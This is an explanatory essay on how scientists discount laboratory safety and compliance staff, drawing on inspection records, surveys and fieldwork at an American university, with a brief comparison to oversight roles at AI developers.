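# Why researchers discount compliance staff, and what it costs oversight in laboratories and at AI developers

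## Who are compliance staff, and what can they require of a scientist?

Compliance staff are employees whose job is to see that other people follow laws and internal rules. Research organisations employ several kinds, because laboratories work with toxic chemicals, infectious agents, radioactive materials, human volunteers and public money, and different rules govern each. These staff inspect, advise, keep records and report. They seldom outrank the scientists whose work they check, and a scientist of high standing can often ignore their findings.

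During a routine inspection of a chemistry laboratory, a safety officer might see a student handling a flammable liquid without a lab coat. The officer enters the finding in a database and emails the professor in charge, the principal investigator (PI), who is formally responsible for what happens in the laboratory. The PI does not reply. Six months later the officer comes back, finds another student without a coat, and sends another email. The officer has done everything the job requires without changing anything in the laboratory.

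### Who inspects, who approves and who can stop work

The officer in this example works for the environment, health and safety (EHS) office, which inspects laboratories and advises on hazards. Within the office, a biosafety officer oversees work with biological agents such as viruses and toxins, and a health physicist oversees work with radioactive materials. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared these two groups at one American university and found their formal duties almost identical. Both helped scientists obtain the internal licence a laboratory needs before using these materials, trained researchers, inspected laboratories and answered for the university's compliance with the law. Most had a master's degree, and a few had doctorates. Their professional certificates require at least six years of responsible experience.

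Such an officer can do less about a violation. Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, quotes an early job description in *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (2023), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. The description comes from a 1979 monograph by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. In it, the officer's principal function is to advise the PI, the laboratory worker and the institution's biosafety committee. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy on which comments closed in October, lists four duties: inspecting laboratories, reporting significant problems and violations to the committee and the institution, investigating incidents and giving technical advice. The list is open-ended, but it includes no power to halt an experiment.

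Biosafety committees have the power to approve experiments. The current guidelines (NIH, 2024) cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. For the riskier categories of experiment, the PI must file a signed document describing the source of the DNA, the organisms that will carry it and the containment conditions, and get the committee's approval before starting. For a less risky category, the PI only has to notify the committee when work starts, and some experiments are exempt. The draft policy would also cover naturally occurring pathogens, which the current guidelines leave out, and would limit each approval to three years. According to the table of changes from NIH (2026), it would let a single committee member approve certain low-risk work, which the current rules forbid.

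Compliance staff serve on these committees and sometimes chair them. At Huising's university, the chief biosafety officer chaired the committee on biohazards and the chief health physicist chaired the one on radiation. The draft policy would require an institution with high-containment laboratories to give its biosafety officer a vote on a committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. At Virginia Tech, the committee also reviews the officer's inspection results and any policy violations, so a finding that a PI ignores can still reach a body with more authority than the officer.

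NIH describes three pillars of oversight in biomedical research: biosafety committees, animal care committees and the institutional review boards that protect human subjects. Federal rules on human subjects allow a review board to approve a study, require changes, refuse it, or suspend it once it is under way. Internal auditors have less power to withhold approval. In Huising's account, they ask managers and accountants to adopt particular practices so that the organisation meets accounting standards. Those asked may resent the request, and other managers can settle any dispute that follows.

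Once an experiment is running, any penalty that could follow a safety finding is often remote. Gillum counts five significant American systems of biosafety governance. Only the rules on bloodborne pathogens and those on "select agents", a federal list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, carry penalties. The others are conditions of government funding, and an institution that breaches them does not always lose its money. The draft policy also relies on funding conditions. NIH could attach special terms to an award or end it, but that is a federal agency's decision about an institution, far removed from a safety officer's finding that someone wasn't wearing a lab coat.

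### Eastern University

Much of what sociologists know about these roles in practice comes from a private research university in the eastern United States, given the pseudonym "Eastern University", which has more than 500 laboratories. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) draws on six years of fieldwork there. Huising's comparison of biosafety officers and health physicists is also based on research at the university.

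In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern for five days as part of an initiative on higher education. The university had a clean environmental record, with no spills, leaks or toxic emissions. Huising and Silbey report that the inspectors nonetheless recorded more than 3,000 violations of federal environmental law, all but one of which both the agency and the university regarded as minor. (Huising's later article mentions no major violations.) The inspectors were more troubled that they could not work out who was responsible for what. Some laboratories were models of good practice, while others had never had an accident but could not show what they did to prevent one.

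Eastern negotiated a consent decree, a legal settlement in which it admitted no violation or liability. In return, it promised to create a management system over five years. Such a system is a set of roles, inspections, records and consequences through which an organisation polices itself. Until then, the specialists had run compliance largely as they saw fit. The new system made the scientists and their departments responsible for it, and moved the specialists back to training, licensing and advice on unusual risks.

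Each department hired an EHS coordinator, or shared one with a neighbouring department, to help the scientists. Coordinators were generalists with some laboratory experience; the biology department's coordinator had been a technician at a local hospital. They inspected laboratories, judged what they found and tried to persuade researchers to correct persistent problems. Most specialists regarded them as interlopers. The coordinators reported to department chairs, who took little notice unless something went wrong.

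The coordinators often did not know what they could require. City rules called for corridors free of obstruction, but the scientists kept freezers, centrifuges, desks and bicycles in theirs. When a coordinator asked the central safety specialist how much clearance a corridor needed, the specialist had no figure and judged each corridor in each building individually. A city inspector had recently emptied a whole building until its corridors were clear enough, and the scientists, worried about their experiments, were begging the coordinators to find out what would pass. The scientists took the rule seriously, but the coordinators had no answer for them. One department administrator said the coordinators lost some face each time this happened.

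### Two hierarchies

A university has two chains of command, and *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes how they meet at Eastern. Professors govern the faculty side together by discussion and consensus. The administrative side is a conventional bureaucracy in which orders pass down through the ranks. Safety staff belong to the bureaucracy and have less prestige than the professors, so an EHS officer is not a professor's superior in either chain.

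The committee that designed Eastern's system placed legal responsibility for compliance entirely on the academic side, from the professor upwards, and exempted the support staff. This makes sense because the PI directs the people at the bench and is best placed to change how they work. NIH likewise expects PIs to supervise their staff and correct errors. Eastern's lead attorney told the committee that it could assign helpers to a PI but must not relieve the PI of the duty. But the arrangement is awkward, because the person who must correct a fault outranks the person who finds it. Huising and Silbey describe a committee troubled by how to get the faculty's attention and who would tell a professor that a laboratory was out of compliance.

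The committee decided that professors had to sign a list of their responsibilities, everyone had to complete safety training, and the university would inspect each laboratory twice a year. It also set consequences by severity. A minor lapse would lead to a conversation, usually with no written record. A moderately serious one could bring a warning, a review by peers or a suspension of activities until the laboratory had a plan to fix the problem. A very serious incident could lead to loss of research funds, closure of the laboratory or dismissal. A university-wide committee held ultimate responsibility for discipline. Very few incidents reached the higher levels. An audit later found that the system's design was fully compliant, but that many faculty members did not know the system well.

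### Formal authority and obedience

Compliance staff have some formal authority, which is the right, given by law or an organisation, to issue instructions. Huising argues that this right does not guarantee obedience, because authority is a relation between two parties, and the people receiving the instructions choose, more or less consciously, whether to follow them.

Huising compares compliance staff with the traditional professions. A patient visits a doctor voluntarily, wants to get better and suffers the consequences of ignoring the advice. A professor does not choose the biosafety officer and cannot dismiss one. The officer's advice solves a legal problem for the university but may slow the professor's experiment. Patients also depend on their doctor, whereas the officer depends on the professor's cooperation to show managers that the job is getting done. Some staff compensate with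 what Huising calls relational authority, the ability to win voluntary compliance through regular contact and useful work.

As a graduate student, Gillum took a class with the campus biosafety officer and learned that the people with authority to shut a laboratory in theory could not always do it in practice. The class also discussed how to involve the biosafety committee so that a decision would not seem to come from one person, and how tenured professors often received more leniency than other staff. One officer's memories cannot establish how common this is, although the class evidently treated it as ordinary professional knowledge. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper that draws on conversations with biosafety professionals, compliance staff and researchers, says that biosafety professionals nationally often lack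 the authority or structure to act decisively. Members of a profession have an interest in saying so, but the complaint fits what Huising observed.

### Discounting and disagreement

Discounting means giving a finding or instruction less weight because of who issued it. A PI may deny that the finding matters, dispute that the officer saw a real hazard, or forward the officer's email to a student and forget it.

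A scientist can also reject a rule on its merits. A chemist who argues that a lab coat adds nothing when a student is weighing table salt would presumably say the same to a dean. One way to distinguish this from discounting the officer is to ask whether the PI would have acted on the same words from the head of department or an admired colleague. If so, the officer's standing made the difference. In practice the motives mix, and a PI who resents the officer may still have a good technical point.

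Some findings go uncorrected for neither reason. Eastern's inspections repeatedly found broken eyewash stations and fume hoods, and the repairs depended on a facilities office that, according to Huising and Silbey, was notoriously behind in its work. A broken eyewash, a principled objection and an ignored email can all look the same in an inspection database, so counts of violations alone cannot show that researchers discount compliance staff. Better evidence comes from interviews about how PIs respond, or from comparisons of different compliance staff overseeing the same laboratories. Huising's study is close to such a comparison, since the biosafety officers and health physicists she studied oversaw the same 71 laboratories.

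### The limits of one site

Huising's article and the two by Huising and Silbey all describe Eastern, and the fieldwork for the latter two ended in 2007. Because all three closely observe the same case, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Huising and Silbey chose Eastern partly because it was a favourable case, with administrators who believed in environmental excellence and spent heavily on it. Indifferent management therefore cannot explain the trouble they saw. But professors at a major research university may be unusually powerful, and the Eastern studies do not show how often the same trouble occurs at teaching colleges or in company laboratories.

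Gray and Silbey's *Governing Inside the Organization* (2014) combines observations from trucking, manufacturing and scientific research. In all three fields, people saw the regulator as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, and their view varied with their expertise, their autonomy and how often they dealt with regulators. This makes it less likely that Eastern's difficulties were unique to Eastern, but it doesn't establish how common such difficulties are.

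AI developers have counterparts to several of these roles. Responsible AI staff look for harms in a company's systems, while lawyers, policy staff and auditors check technical work they do not do themselves. At the developers of the most capable models, some employees administer a safety framework, the published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, are more like visiting inspectors.

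## What do chemists, biologists and engineers say about safety rules and safety staff?

Most researchers surveyed about laboratory safety say that it matters to them and that inspections help. A sizeable minority complain that the rules slow their work, or that training serves compliance more than safety. These answers concern rules, training and inspections. It is harder to find out what researchers think of safety staff, and the best evidence comes from long observation of one chemistry department and one biology department.

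### The 2012 international survey

In December 2008, a fire in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) fatally burned Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant. The university later founded a Center for Laboratory Safety, which worked with Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, a company that sells safety compliance software, to survey scientists in several countries. More than 2,360 people completed the questionnaire over six weeks in the summer of 2012, according to Lab Manager's *Lab safety practices fall short of perceived safety* (2013).

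The organisers emailed scientists who had registered on Nature's website and asked research leaders to pass the questionnaire on to their laboratories. Nobody knows how many people received it that way, so a meaningful response rate can't be calculated. Most respondents worked in the United States or Britain. Some safety experts said the survey's nearly 100 questions were too broad and unfocused to support definite conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, which Nature first published in January 2013.

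About 86% of respondents believed their laboratory was a safe place to work, and 95% said safety was very or quite important to them personally. Just under half had suffered an injury, most commonly a cut or a needle prick, and 30% had witnessed at least one injury that needed medical attention. More than a quarter of junior researchers had hidden an injury from their supervisor, or at least not reported it. Feeling safe after a needle prick is not irrational, but 54% of respondents did not wear a lab coat at all times, and 40% had received no training on the specific hazards they worked with.

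The survey's respondents most often chose "time and hassle" and "apathy" as barriers to better safety. Slightly fewer chose poor understanding of the requirements, lack of leadership, and a focus on compliance over safety. One researcher wrote that more paperwork, if anything, made a laboratory less safe. Another complained that training taught blind compliance to avoid liability and never explained the reason for each measure.

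Two-thirds of respondents nevertheless thought that inspections improved safety. Opinion on training was more divided: two-fifths felt that it focused on regulations instead of safety, while 32% disagreed. Close to one-fifth said that safety rules had harmed their productivity, fewer than the stereotype of the resentful scientist would suggest. Neal Langerman, a chemical safety consultant, told Nature that these respondents were wrong and had fallen for an urban myth. An opinion survey cannot show who is right, but his remark shows that safety professionals sometimes dismiss researchers too.

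Senior scientists gave more favourable answers than junior ones. Among senior researchers, 94% thought that appropriate safety measures were in place, compared with 69% of juniors. Over a third of seniors said that safety took precedence over everything else in the laboratory, compared with 12% of juniors. Seniors were also significantly more likely to say that inspections improved safety.

This seems to conflict with the common view that professors are the obstacle. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), an expert committee's report on academic chemistry, says that principal investigators (PIs) may see inspections by outsiders as a barrier to their projects and a violation of academic freedom. The committee gives no survey data for this judgement. Both could be true, since a professor can approve of inspections in general and still ignore an email about a missing lab coat.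 The senior group described in Laboratory News' *Are you safe in your lab?* also included senior staff from industry as well as PIs and professors.

Seniors may also know less about what happens at the bench. Only 26% of them said people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with about 40% of juniors. More than half of the juniors spent over 40 hours a week in the laboratory, compared with a fifth of the seniors. 40% of supervised respondents said their supervisor did not regularly check whether they were working safely. An officer who emails the PI about a problem may therefore be writing to the person in the laboratory least likely to have seen it.

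The sharpest difference between countries was in how scientists assessed risks before an experiment. Almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organisation's approved form, while only a quarter of Americans did, and more than half of the Americans assessed risk informally. The difference had little to do with attitudes, since Britain's Health and Safety Executive requires the form.

### Universities, government laboratories and companies

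Imke Schröder of UCLA and four colleagues analysed the American answers to the same survey, from 991 people in universities, 133 in government laboratories and 120 in industry. Their comparison, which appeared online in 2015 and in print the following year, reuses the 2012 data, so it cannot count as a second confirmation of the earlier results. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, give the main figures:

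| Researchers who reported that they | Universities | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| assessed risk | 18% | 36% | 43% |

The last row probably depends on what counted as an assessment, since so many Americans said they assessed risk informally. The large gap in protective clothing is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that industrial researchers think more highly of their safety staff. A company can discipline a chemist much more easily than a university can discipline a professor, and the work differs too. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* points to turnover, because departing students take their knowledge of safe practice with them when a lab has no experienced core of researchers.

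Schröder's team also found that 15% of researchers believed safety regulations interfered with productivity and 23% believed they impeded scientific discovery. About 70% of the university researchers had received safety training, usually from EHS officers. Only 35% had received additional training from their PI, which means many researchers heard about safety mainly from the safety office.

The PI's behaviour seemed to matter a good deal. UCLA's press release, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), gives figures for junior university researchers. Of those whose PI did not actively support safety, 72% reported witnessing or experiencing three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose PI actively checked on it. Schröder cautioned that the link was not necessarily causal. The figures are hard to reconcile with the full survey, in which only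 30% of respondents had witnessed even one major injury, so the contrast between the two kinds of PI is more believable than either percentage. The percentages may describe a smaller group, such as juniors who had already seen some injury.

Schröder later reported that more than half of academic researchers underestimated their risk, according to *What Affects Researchers’ Risk Perception in Academic Labs?* (Bechtold, 2018), an account of a conference session. Age, experience, safety training and the PI made no difference to how risky people thought their work was. "Underestimated" seems to mean that researchers rated the risk lower than their employers did, and employers can be wrong. Still, researchers wore coats and eye protection much more often when they thought the risk was high, so someone who thinks a solvent is harmless will probably not wear goggles, whoever asks. Researchers wore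 gloves partly to keep bacteria and skin oils out of their experiments.

### Smaller surveys

Later surveys have mostly been small. Ayi and Hon questioned 56 people in chemistry and biology laboratories at a medium-sized Canadian university. Ménard and Trant report that 88% described safety as a high priority in their laboratory, but only 40% always wore protective equipment when working and 27% never assessed risk before an experiment. The barriers respondents named were time and hassle, apathy, inadequate training and competing priorities. Respondents in a pilot study at two Hong Kong universities gave safety a higher priority than those in the 2012 survey, but the study found similar weaknesses in training and risk assessment.

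For *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (2022), Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues surveyed chemistry and chemical engineering in 2019 and 2020. They sent a questionnaire to about 150 PIs at five American universities and received 31 responses (roughly 21%), 26 of them complete. They sent a separate questionnaire to about 60 industrial partners and received 26 complete responses. They warned that people who care about safety may have been the most likely to reply.

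Most of the academic respondents thought their own research group had a stronger safety culture than their department or university. They might be right, since their groups were probably careful ones. But if most scientists believe their own laboratory is better than those around it, they have a reason to think inspectors should spend their time elsewhere.

Respondents also described who does the safety work. Of 24 respondents, 21 said that their group had a student safety leader. Among the 23 whose laboratories trained newcomers in local hazards, 18 said that the group's safety officer gave the training, and fewer than three named the PI. Giving a student this job could be sensible delegation or a way for the PI to stop thinking about safety, and the numbers are consistent with both. Respondents counted unannounced inspections among the most effective measures in their group or school, along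 with regular discussion of safety in group meetings and a safety officer who ensured compliance.

### What the answers leave out

Ménard and Trant strongly criticise this literature. All the studies of protective equipment they reviewed relied on self-reports. Researchers know they are supposed to wear a lab coat, and some will exaggerate how often they do, perhaps without meaning to, so actual use may be lower than the surveys suggest. Nobody had yet gathered better figures by watching people work, or tested whether researchers who value safety behave more safely. One study found that a training programme improved undergraduates' self-reported knowledge, perceptions and attitudes, but not their behaviour.

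Self-selection is another problem, and the direction of the bias is uncertain. People who take safety seriously may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, as Ezenwa and colleagues suspected of their respondents, but so may people with a grievance against the safety office. The 2012 respondent who wanted to select "apathy" three times clearly felt strongly about the subject.

Natural scientists designed most of the studies, often without help from people trained to study behaviour. In the Chemical Institute of Canada's *Taking a hard look at safety culture in academic laboratories*, Trant, a chemist, suggested that natural scientists may believe so firmly in their own research approach that they think psychologists have nothing to teach them. This is one chemist's opinion, but the attitude it describes is similar to the one scientists are accused of showing towards safety officers.

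The surveys' most serious weakness as evidence on whether researchers discount safety staff is that they don't separate attitudes to rules from attitudes to people. A researcher who says that training is "focused on compliance" could be criticising the regulations, the course or the person teaching it. Surveys of administrative burden have the same problem, because they measure time lost to paperwork. Ménard and Trant suggest that researchers may see EHS officers as "interlopers" without enough practical experience to be worth obeying, but they offer this as a possibility and support it with another commentary. A survey could separate the two attitudes by giving all respondents the same instruction and telling half that it came from a safety officer and half that it came from an admired colleague, but none of the surveys above reports such a test.

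### Chemists and biologists at Eastern

In the 2012 survey, 60% of chemists but only 30% of neuroscientists agreed that laboratory safety could improve. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, closely examines one such difference between fields, using the fieldwork at Eastern University. The chemistry and biology departments there occupied adjoining buildings and together produced about 70% of the campus's hazardous waste. Both used chemical solvents and radioactive materials. Responses to the new management system varied by department, although Silbey had expected them to vary with a laboratory's hazards, its past record or the way its PI ran it.

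The biologists objected at first. At a meeting about the new safety system, the first professor to speak asked why they didn't just tell the authorities they didn't want to do it, and the others laughed. Their most persistent complaint was that their students needed the time for research. They saw the regulations as an outside constraint on science, whereas the chemists saw safety as part of being a good chemist and said they already handled it better than the university could. When one biologist kept insisting there was no time for bureaucracy, a chemist almost leapt across the table to object.

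The chemists thought much less of the safety staff than the biologists did. One told Silbey that the inspectors "weren't as smart in chemistry as we are". Inspectors had criticised how researchers used chemicals without knowing the chemicals' structure and properties themselves, and had lost credibility with the students. In a planning meeting, the chemistry department's representative said that the department did not trust the central staff and that they were deficient in basic science. The biologists eventually asked the same staff for training, standard procedures and a poster of the ten most important rules to hang above every sink.

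The chemists accepted the safety rules but looked down on the safety officers, while the biologists resented the rules but were glad of the officers' help. A questionnaire would therefore have made the chemists look more cooperative if it covered only the rules, and the biologists if it covered only the staff.

The two departments also disagreed about who should employ the new EHS coordinators. The biologists wanted the central administration to employ them, because they doubted that a member of the department's own staff could tell a senior professor that a laboratory was dirty or dangerous. The chemists wanted their department to employ them, because they thought only a member of the department would command enough respect to influence anyone in it. Both groups assumed that professors would weigh an instruction by who gave it. Because it came from the scientists themselves, this assumption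 is perhaps the most direct evidence of discounting in Silbey's account.

The university compromised by pairing each department's coordinator with a partner in the central EHS office. By her second month, the biology coordinator was handling crises and reorganising hazardous practices with little resistance. The first chemistry coordinator left within three weeks, unhappy with her lack of authority and autonomy, and the department went through several more people before accepting one. The chemists refused to use the university's inspection form for about six months, although the planners had adapted it from the chemists' own form.

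Since 1990, a federal rule known as the Lab Standard had allowed laboratories to write their own safety plans. Most departments left theirs unused, but chemistry used its plan to set up unannounced inspections, twice a year, by a professor and a graduate student. One of the university's attorneys told Silbey that the chemists were more an organisational problem than a safety problem, because the EPA wanted consistency across the campus.

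Both departments eventually complied, and the twice-yearly inspections recorded indistinguishable numbers of violations in each. Contempt for the central staff apparently did not make the chemistry laboratories worse. This comparison calls for some caution because, under the final arrangement, the chemists' own committee carried out one of the two yearly inspections without anyone from the central office.

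Silbey traces the difference to the history and organisation of the two sciences. Chemists have worked with fumes and fire for centuries, and they send their students to companies with strict safety rules. One chemist did not want DuPont complaining that Eastern trained its students badly. Modern molecular biology is much younger, and it came under regulation in the 1970s during a public panic over recombinant DNA. Biology laboratories also employ managers and technicians who can take on safety work, while a chemistry professor usually deals directly with students. Silbey suspects that this last difference may matter most, but two departments are too few to be sure. Silbey also notes that some biologists welcomed the system and some chemists did not.

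To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Silbey's team surveyed EHS managers at several hundred American universities and received 177 responses. Safety procedures were more established in laboratories where the chemistry department was heavily involved in safety policy, whether or not the biology department was too. This supports the idea that chemistry is different. But the managers were describing other people's laboratories, and their answers do not show whether chemists elsewhere also look down on safety staff.

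### Physicists and engineers

There is little evidence on physicists and engineers. Ezenwa and colleagues included chemical engineers but did not report their answers separately from the chemists'. Silbey cites earlier research in which nanotechnologists and materials scientists reacted with extreme hostility to studies of the health risks of their work, arguing that these studies endangered funding and public acceptance. Objecting to research on risk is quite different from ignoring a safety officer.

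The sociologist Benjamin Sims worked in the safety division of Los Alamos National Laboratory from 2000 to 2002. In *Good housekeeping*, he observes that safety concerns in many laboratories can seem trivial compared with the dangers of a construction site or a chemical plant. Safety became more of a concern as researchers began using more exotic chemicals, organisms and forms of radiation, and as governments extended workplace regulation to professional work. This historical argument helps explain why scientists might feel that somebody else's rules have been imposed on them, but it doesn't show how many do.

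In the summer of 2004, Peter Nanos, the director of Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, suspended activities at the laboratory. Brad Lee Holian disputed the accusation that its scientists flouted safety rules in *Is there really a cowboy culture of arrogance at Los Alamos?*, published in Physics Today. McAtee (2005), the head of the safety division, replied in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership*, and explained that Nanos had little confidence that the institution had identified and addressed its risks. Holian answered in Physics Today with accident rates for 2003, which were 1.9 at Los Alamos and between 2.3 and 3.3 at three comparable laboratories. The rate at Los Alamos had been 5.6 in 1997.

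Those figures are evidence that the laboratory was not reckless, but they are weak evidence of whether its physicists listened to McAtee's division. Careful scientists can have few accidents while ignoring the safety office, and a rare catastrophe may not show up in seven years of data.

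## Do the most successful scientists comply less?

At one American research university, laboratories whose principal investigators had more research funding also had more safety violations. The difference was small for a typical laboratory, and may be partly because richer laboratories have more equipment and chemicals to inspect. Safety staff at the university also described a few eminent professors who ignored their findings for years.

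*Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) opens with Sangji's death at UCLA and combines a university's inspection records with interviews. Unlike the surveys of protective clothing, the records don't depend on self-reports. The paper doesn't name the university, but the location, management system and departmental coordinators all match Eastern's, so this is probably another study of Eastern.

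### What the authors counted

From 2006 to 2010, coordinators inspected 236 laboratories in nine departments twice a year and recorded 5,057 violations. These included untidiness, mismanaged chemical waste, missing safety glasses and faulty fume hoods. After each inspection, the PI received the findings and an instruction to fix them. Laboratories averaged 6.59 violations per year, but counts varied widely. Each laboratory kept the same inspection team throughout, and every coordinator used the same form, so a stricter new inspector cannot explain a rise in a laboratory's count.

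Basbug and colleagues examined whether scientists with more status and power had more violations. They measured status by tenure, a permanent post that a professor is very unlikely to lose, which 182 of the 236 PIs had. They measured power by the research money a PI managed each year, since a university depends on the scientists who bring in money and tends to leave them alone. The typical laboratory had roughly $690,000 a year.

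They expected scientists with tenure or more money to have more violations. They also considered that untenured scientists might neglect safety more because they are desperate to publish, but judged that tenured professors at such a competitive university felt much the same pressure.

### Tenure and money

The authors began with a random-effects model, which compares laboratories with one another and follows each one over time. Its fuller versions adjust for the laboratory's headcount, department and publications, and for the PI's age, sex, race, origin and career. The model assumes that any remaining differences between laboratories are unrelated to funding. That is a strong assumption, because a brilliant but disorganised PI might win large grants and also leave waste bottles uncapped.

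They then used a fixed-effects model to test whether a laboratory has more violations in years when it has more money. The model compares each laboratory only with itself in other years, so anything constant about the laboratory, such as the PI's temperament, cannot explain the differences between years.

| Model | Laboratories | Extra violations a year if the PI has tenure | Extra violations a year for each doubling of funds |
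|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, tenure only | 236 | 2.3 | not included |
| Random effects, with adjustments | 170 | 2.9 | not included |
| Random effects, with adjustments and funding | 153 | −0.8 (could be chance) | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a measure of how often others cite the PI | 55 | −2.1 (could be chance) | 0.84 |
| Fixed effects, funding only | 181 | not included | 0.55 (significant only at the 10% level) |

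The model uses the logarithm of funding, so an increase from $500,000 to $1 million has the same estimated effect as one from $1 million to $2 million. In the model with 153 laboratories, the coefficient on logged funding is 0.664. Multiplying this coefficient by the natural logarithm of two, about 0.69, gives the estimated effect of doubling funding.

Suppose two tenured chemists run laboratories of the same size and publish equally often, but one has $500,000 a year and the other $1 million. The model predicts 0.46 more violations a year in the richer laboratory, or about one extra every two years. That is 7% of the mean of 6.59. A third such chemist with $4 million would have about 1.4 more violations a year than the one with $500,000. An inspector would hardly notice the first difference and might not notice the second.

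The laboratories of tenured PIs have 2.3 more violations a year before any adjustment, but funding seems to account for the difference, since tenured professors tend to have more money. The difference remains after the first set of adjustments and disappears when the model includes funding.

Tenure may still matter. The estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from nearly six fewer violations a year to about four more. Tenure may also help professors win grants, in which case adjusting for funding removes part of tenure's own effect. Basbug and colleagues count their hypothesis about tenure as confirmed, based on the model that doesn't adjust for funding. They are right that tenured scientists had more violations, but the evidence that status itself was the cause is weak.

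The funding result is slightly more reliable. In the fixed-effects model it is significant only at the 10% level, so if funding made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate this far from zero up to one time in ten. Researchers usually require one in twenty. The 55-laboratory model gives a larger effect but is unreliable. Its estimate for laboratories headed by women is 7.8 more violations a year, compared with 1.5 in the larger sample, where the difference could be due to chance. An estimate that varies this much between samples probably depends heavily on a few unusual laboratories.

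A further check grouped laboratories into bands by their funding rank within the university. In a year when a laboratory was in the top 5%, it had about 5.6 more violations than the model would predict for the same laboratory in a year below the median. The difference was about 3.2 for laboratories between the 75th and 95th percentiles. For those just above the median, it was 1.4 and could have been chance.

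An extra 5.6 violations would nearly double the average laboratory's count. But at 0.55 violations per doubling of funds, a gap that large would take about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. Either the pattern is concentrated among the very richest laboratories, or the 5.6 estimate is too high. Its margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 9.7. Few laboratories can have climbed from the bottom half to the top 5% in five years, so the estimate must come mostly from laboratories that moved between neighbouring bands.

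### Do busy laboratories just have more to violate?

When a PI wins a large grant, the laboratory usually hires people, buys equipment and orders more chemicals. An inspector then has more containers to check for labels and more people to check for goggles, and may find more violations even if the PI's attitude to safety staff hasn't changed.

Basbug and colleagues tried to deal with this by adjusting for publications and, in the random-effects models, for the number of people in the laboratory. Publications are a rough guide to how much hazardous work a group does, since a group that runs computer simulations can publish a great deal without doing any. The fixed-effects models, including the one that produced the figure of 5.6, do not adjust for laboratory size. This is a serious gap, because staff numbers are likely to grow with funding.

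Inspection records from another university make the worry more concrete. In a student project in public administration, *An Analysis of Laboratory Inspections at the University of Kentucky*, Eldridge (2012) examined 3,980 inspections over three years. The university classifies laboratories by the chemicals they may use. After adjusting for department, laboratories allowed broad use of hazardous chemicals had about 0.88 violations per inspection, compared with 0.29 for those that could neither use nor store them. Eldridge suggested that the work in the more hazardous laboratories may simply be riskier.

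Departments at Kentucky also differed by more than their chemicals could explain. Electrical engineering and mining engineering each had about 0.8 more violations per inspection than expected, an excess larger than the university's average of 0.68 violations per inspection. Plant pathology had about 0.5 fewer than expected. Eldridge could not tell whether management, old buildings or chance was responsible. He had no data on the PIs' rank or funding, so the Kentucky records neither confirm nor contradict the result on money, but they show how strongly the type of work can affect a count.

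A count is also a poor measure of danger. Silbey (2022), in *Why is Regulatory Compliance So Difficult?*, sorted 33 safety practices observed during laboratory fieldwork by how well researchers followed them. Researchers consistently followed 15, including signing the radiation log and putting needles in the proper containers. They decided case by case whether to wear lab coats. They complied only symbolically with three: clearing corridors, keeping stored items at least 18 inches below the ceiling, and dealing with misplaced chemicals.

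The same laboratory could thus be strict about radioactivity but careless about boxes. After someone left a radioactive spill in an oven without signing the log, a message to the group asked the culprit to come forward and warned that the matter would otherwise come up at the next day's meeting. An inspector would record a violation for a crowded corridor in that laboratory or for an unreported radioactive spill in another, and the two would count equally in a simple total.

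The number of violations a PI left uncorrected after hearing about them would be better evidence of discounting than a yearly total. The models of Basbug and colleagues count each laboratory's violations per year without separating new faults from old ones. A large laboratory that fixes everything promptly and then makes fresh mistakes could therefore have the same total as a small one that never fixes anything. Kentucky's inspectors have separate categories for serious violations that recur at two consecutive inspections and for violations that persist through three or more. Matching such records to PIs' funding would be a much better test.

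The inspectors may also have affected the counts. If they hesitated to write up a famous professor, the true gap between rich and poor laboratories would be larger than recorded. If they looked harder at big laboratories because more could go wrong there, the true gap would be smaller. We can't tell from the records which happened.

Even if busy laboratories naturally accumulate violations, they may be able to correct them without doing less science. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) examines 592 chemistry laboratories at the University of California, which tightened its safety rules considerably after Sangji's death. At UCLA alone, inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012. The study compares the 512 laboratories that handle chemicals or biological materials with the 80 that do only theory and computing, which the new rules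 barely affected.

After 2008, the experimental laboratories published about 0.28 fewer papers a year relative to the theoretical ones, a drop of roughly 3% that the authors could not distinguish from zero. Giving more weight to the laboratories that had published most before 2008 did not change the conclusion. Galasso and colleagues measured papers, not violations, so they cannot show that the most productive groups became more compliant. But their result makes it harder for a successful PI to argue that obeying the rules would severely harm the laboratory's work.

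### Deny, dispute, delegate

Basbug and colleagues also conducted 105 interviews, lasting half an hour to two hours, with departmental coordinators and central safety staff. From these they identified three ways high-ranking PIs avoid dealing with a finding.

A PI who denies considers the rule irrelevant, ignores the report and fixes nothing. One coordinator's most difficult laboratory had the same findings for several years. The coordinator would go through them with the student or technician responsible for safety, return a few weeks later and find nothing done. When the department's safety committee intervened, the PI said he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important". He then began asking for the reasons behind the rules and became more involved, although the laboratory still needed prodding.

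A PI who disputes a finding accepts that the rule exists but argues, for example, that there isn't that much waste in the containers or that this particular experiment doesn't require a lab coat. One professor sent a coordinator a long email saying that the reported problems were not issues in his laboratory, which the coordinator remembered as "a little bit vicious".

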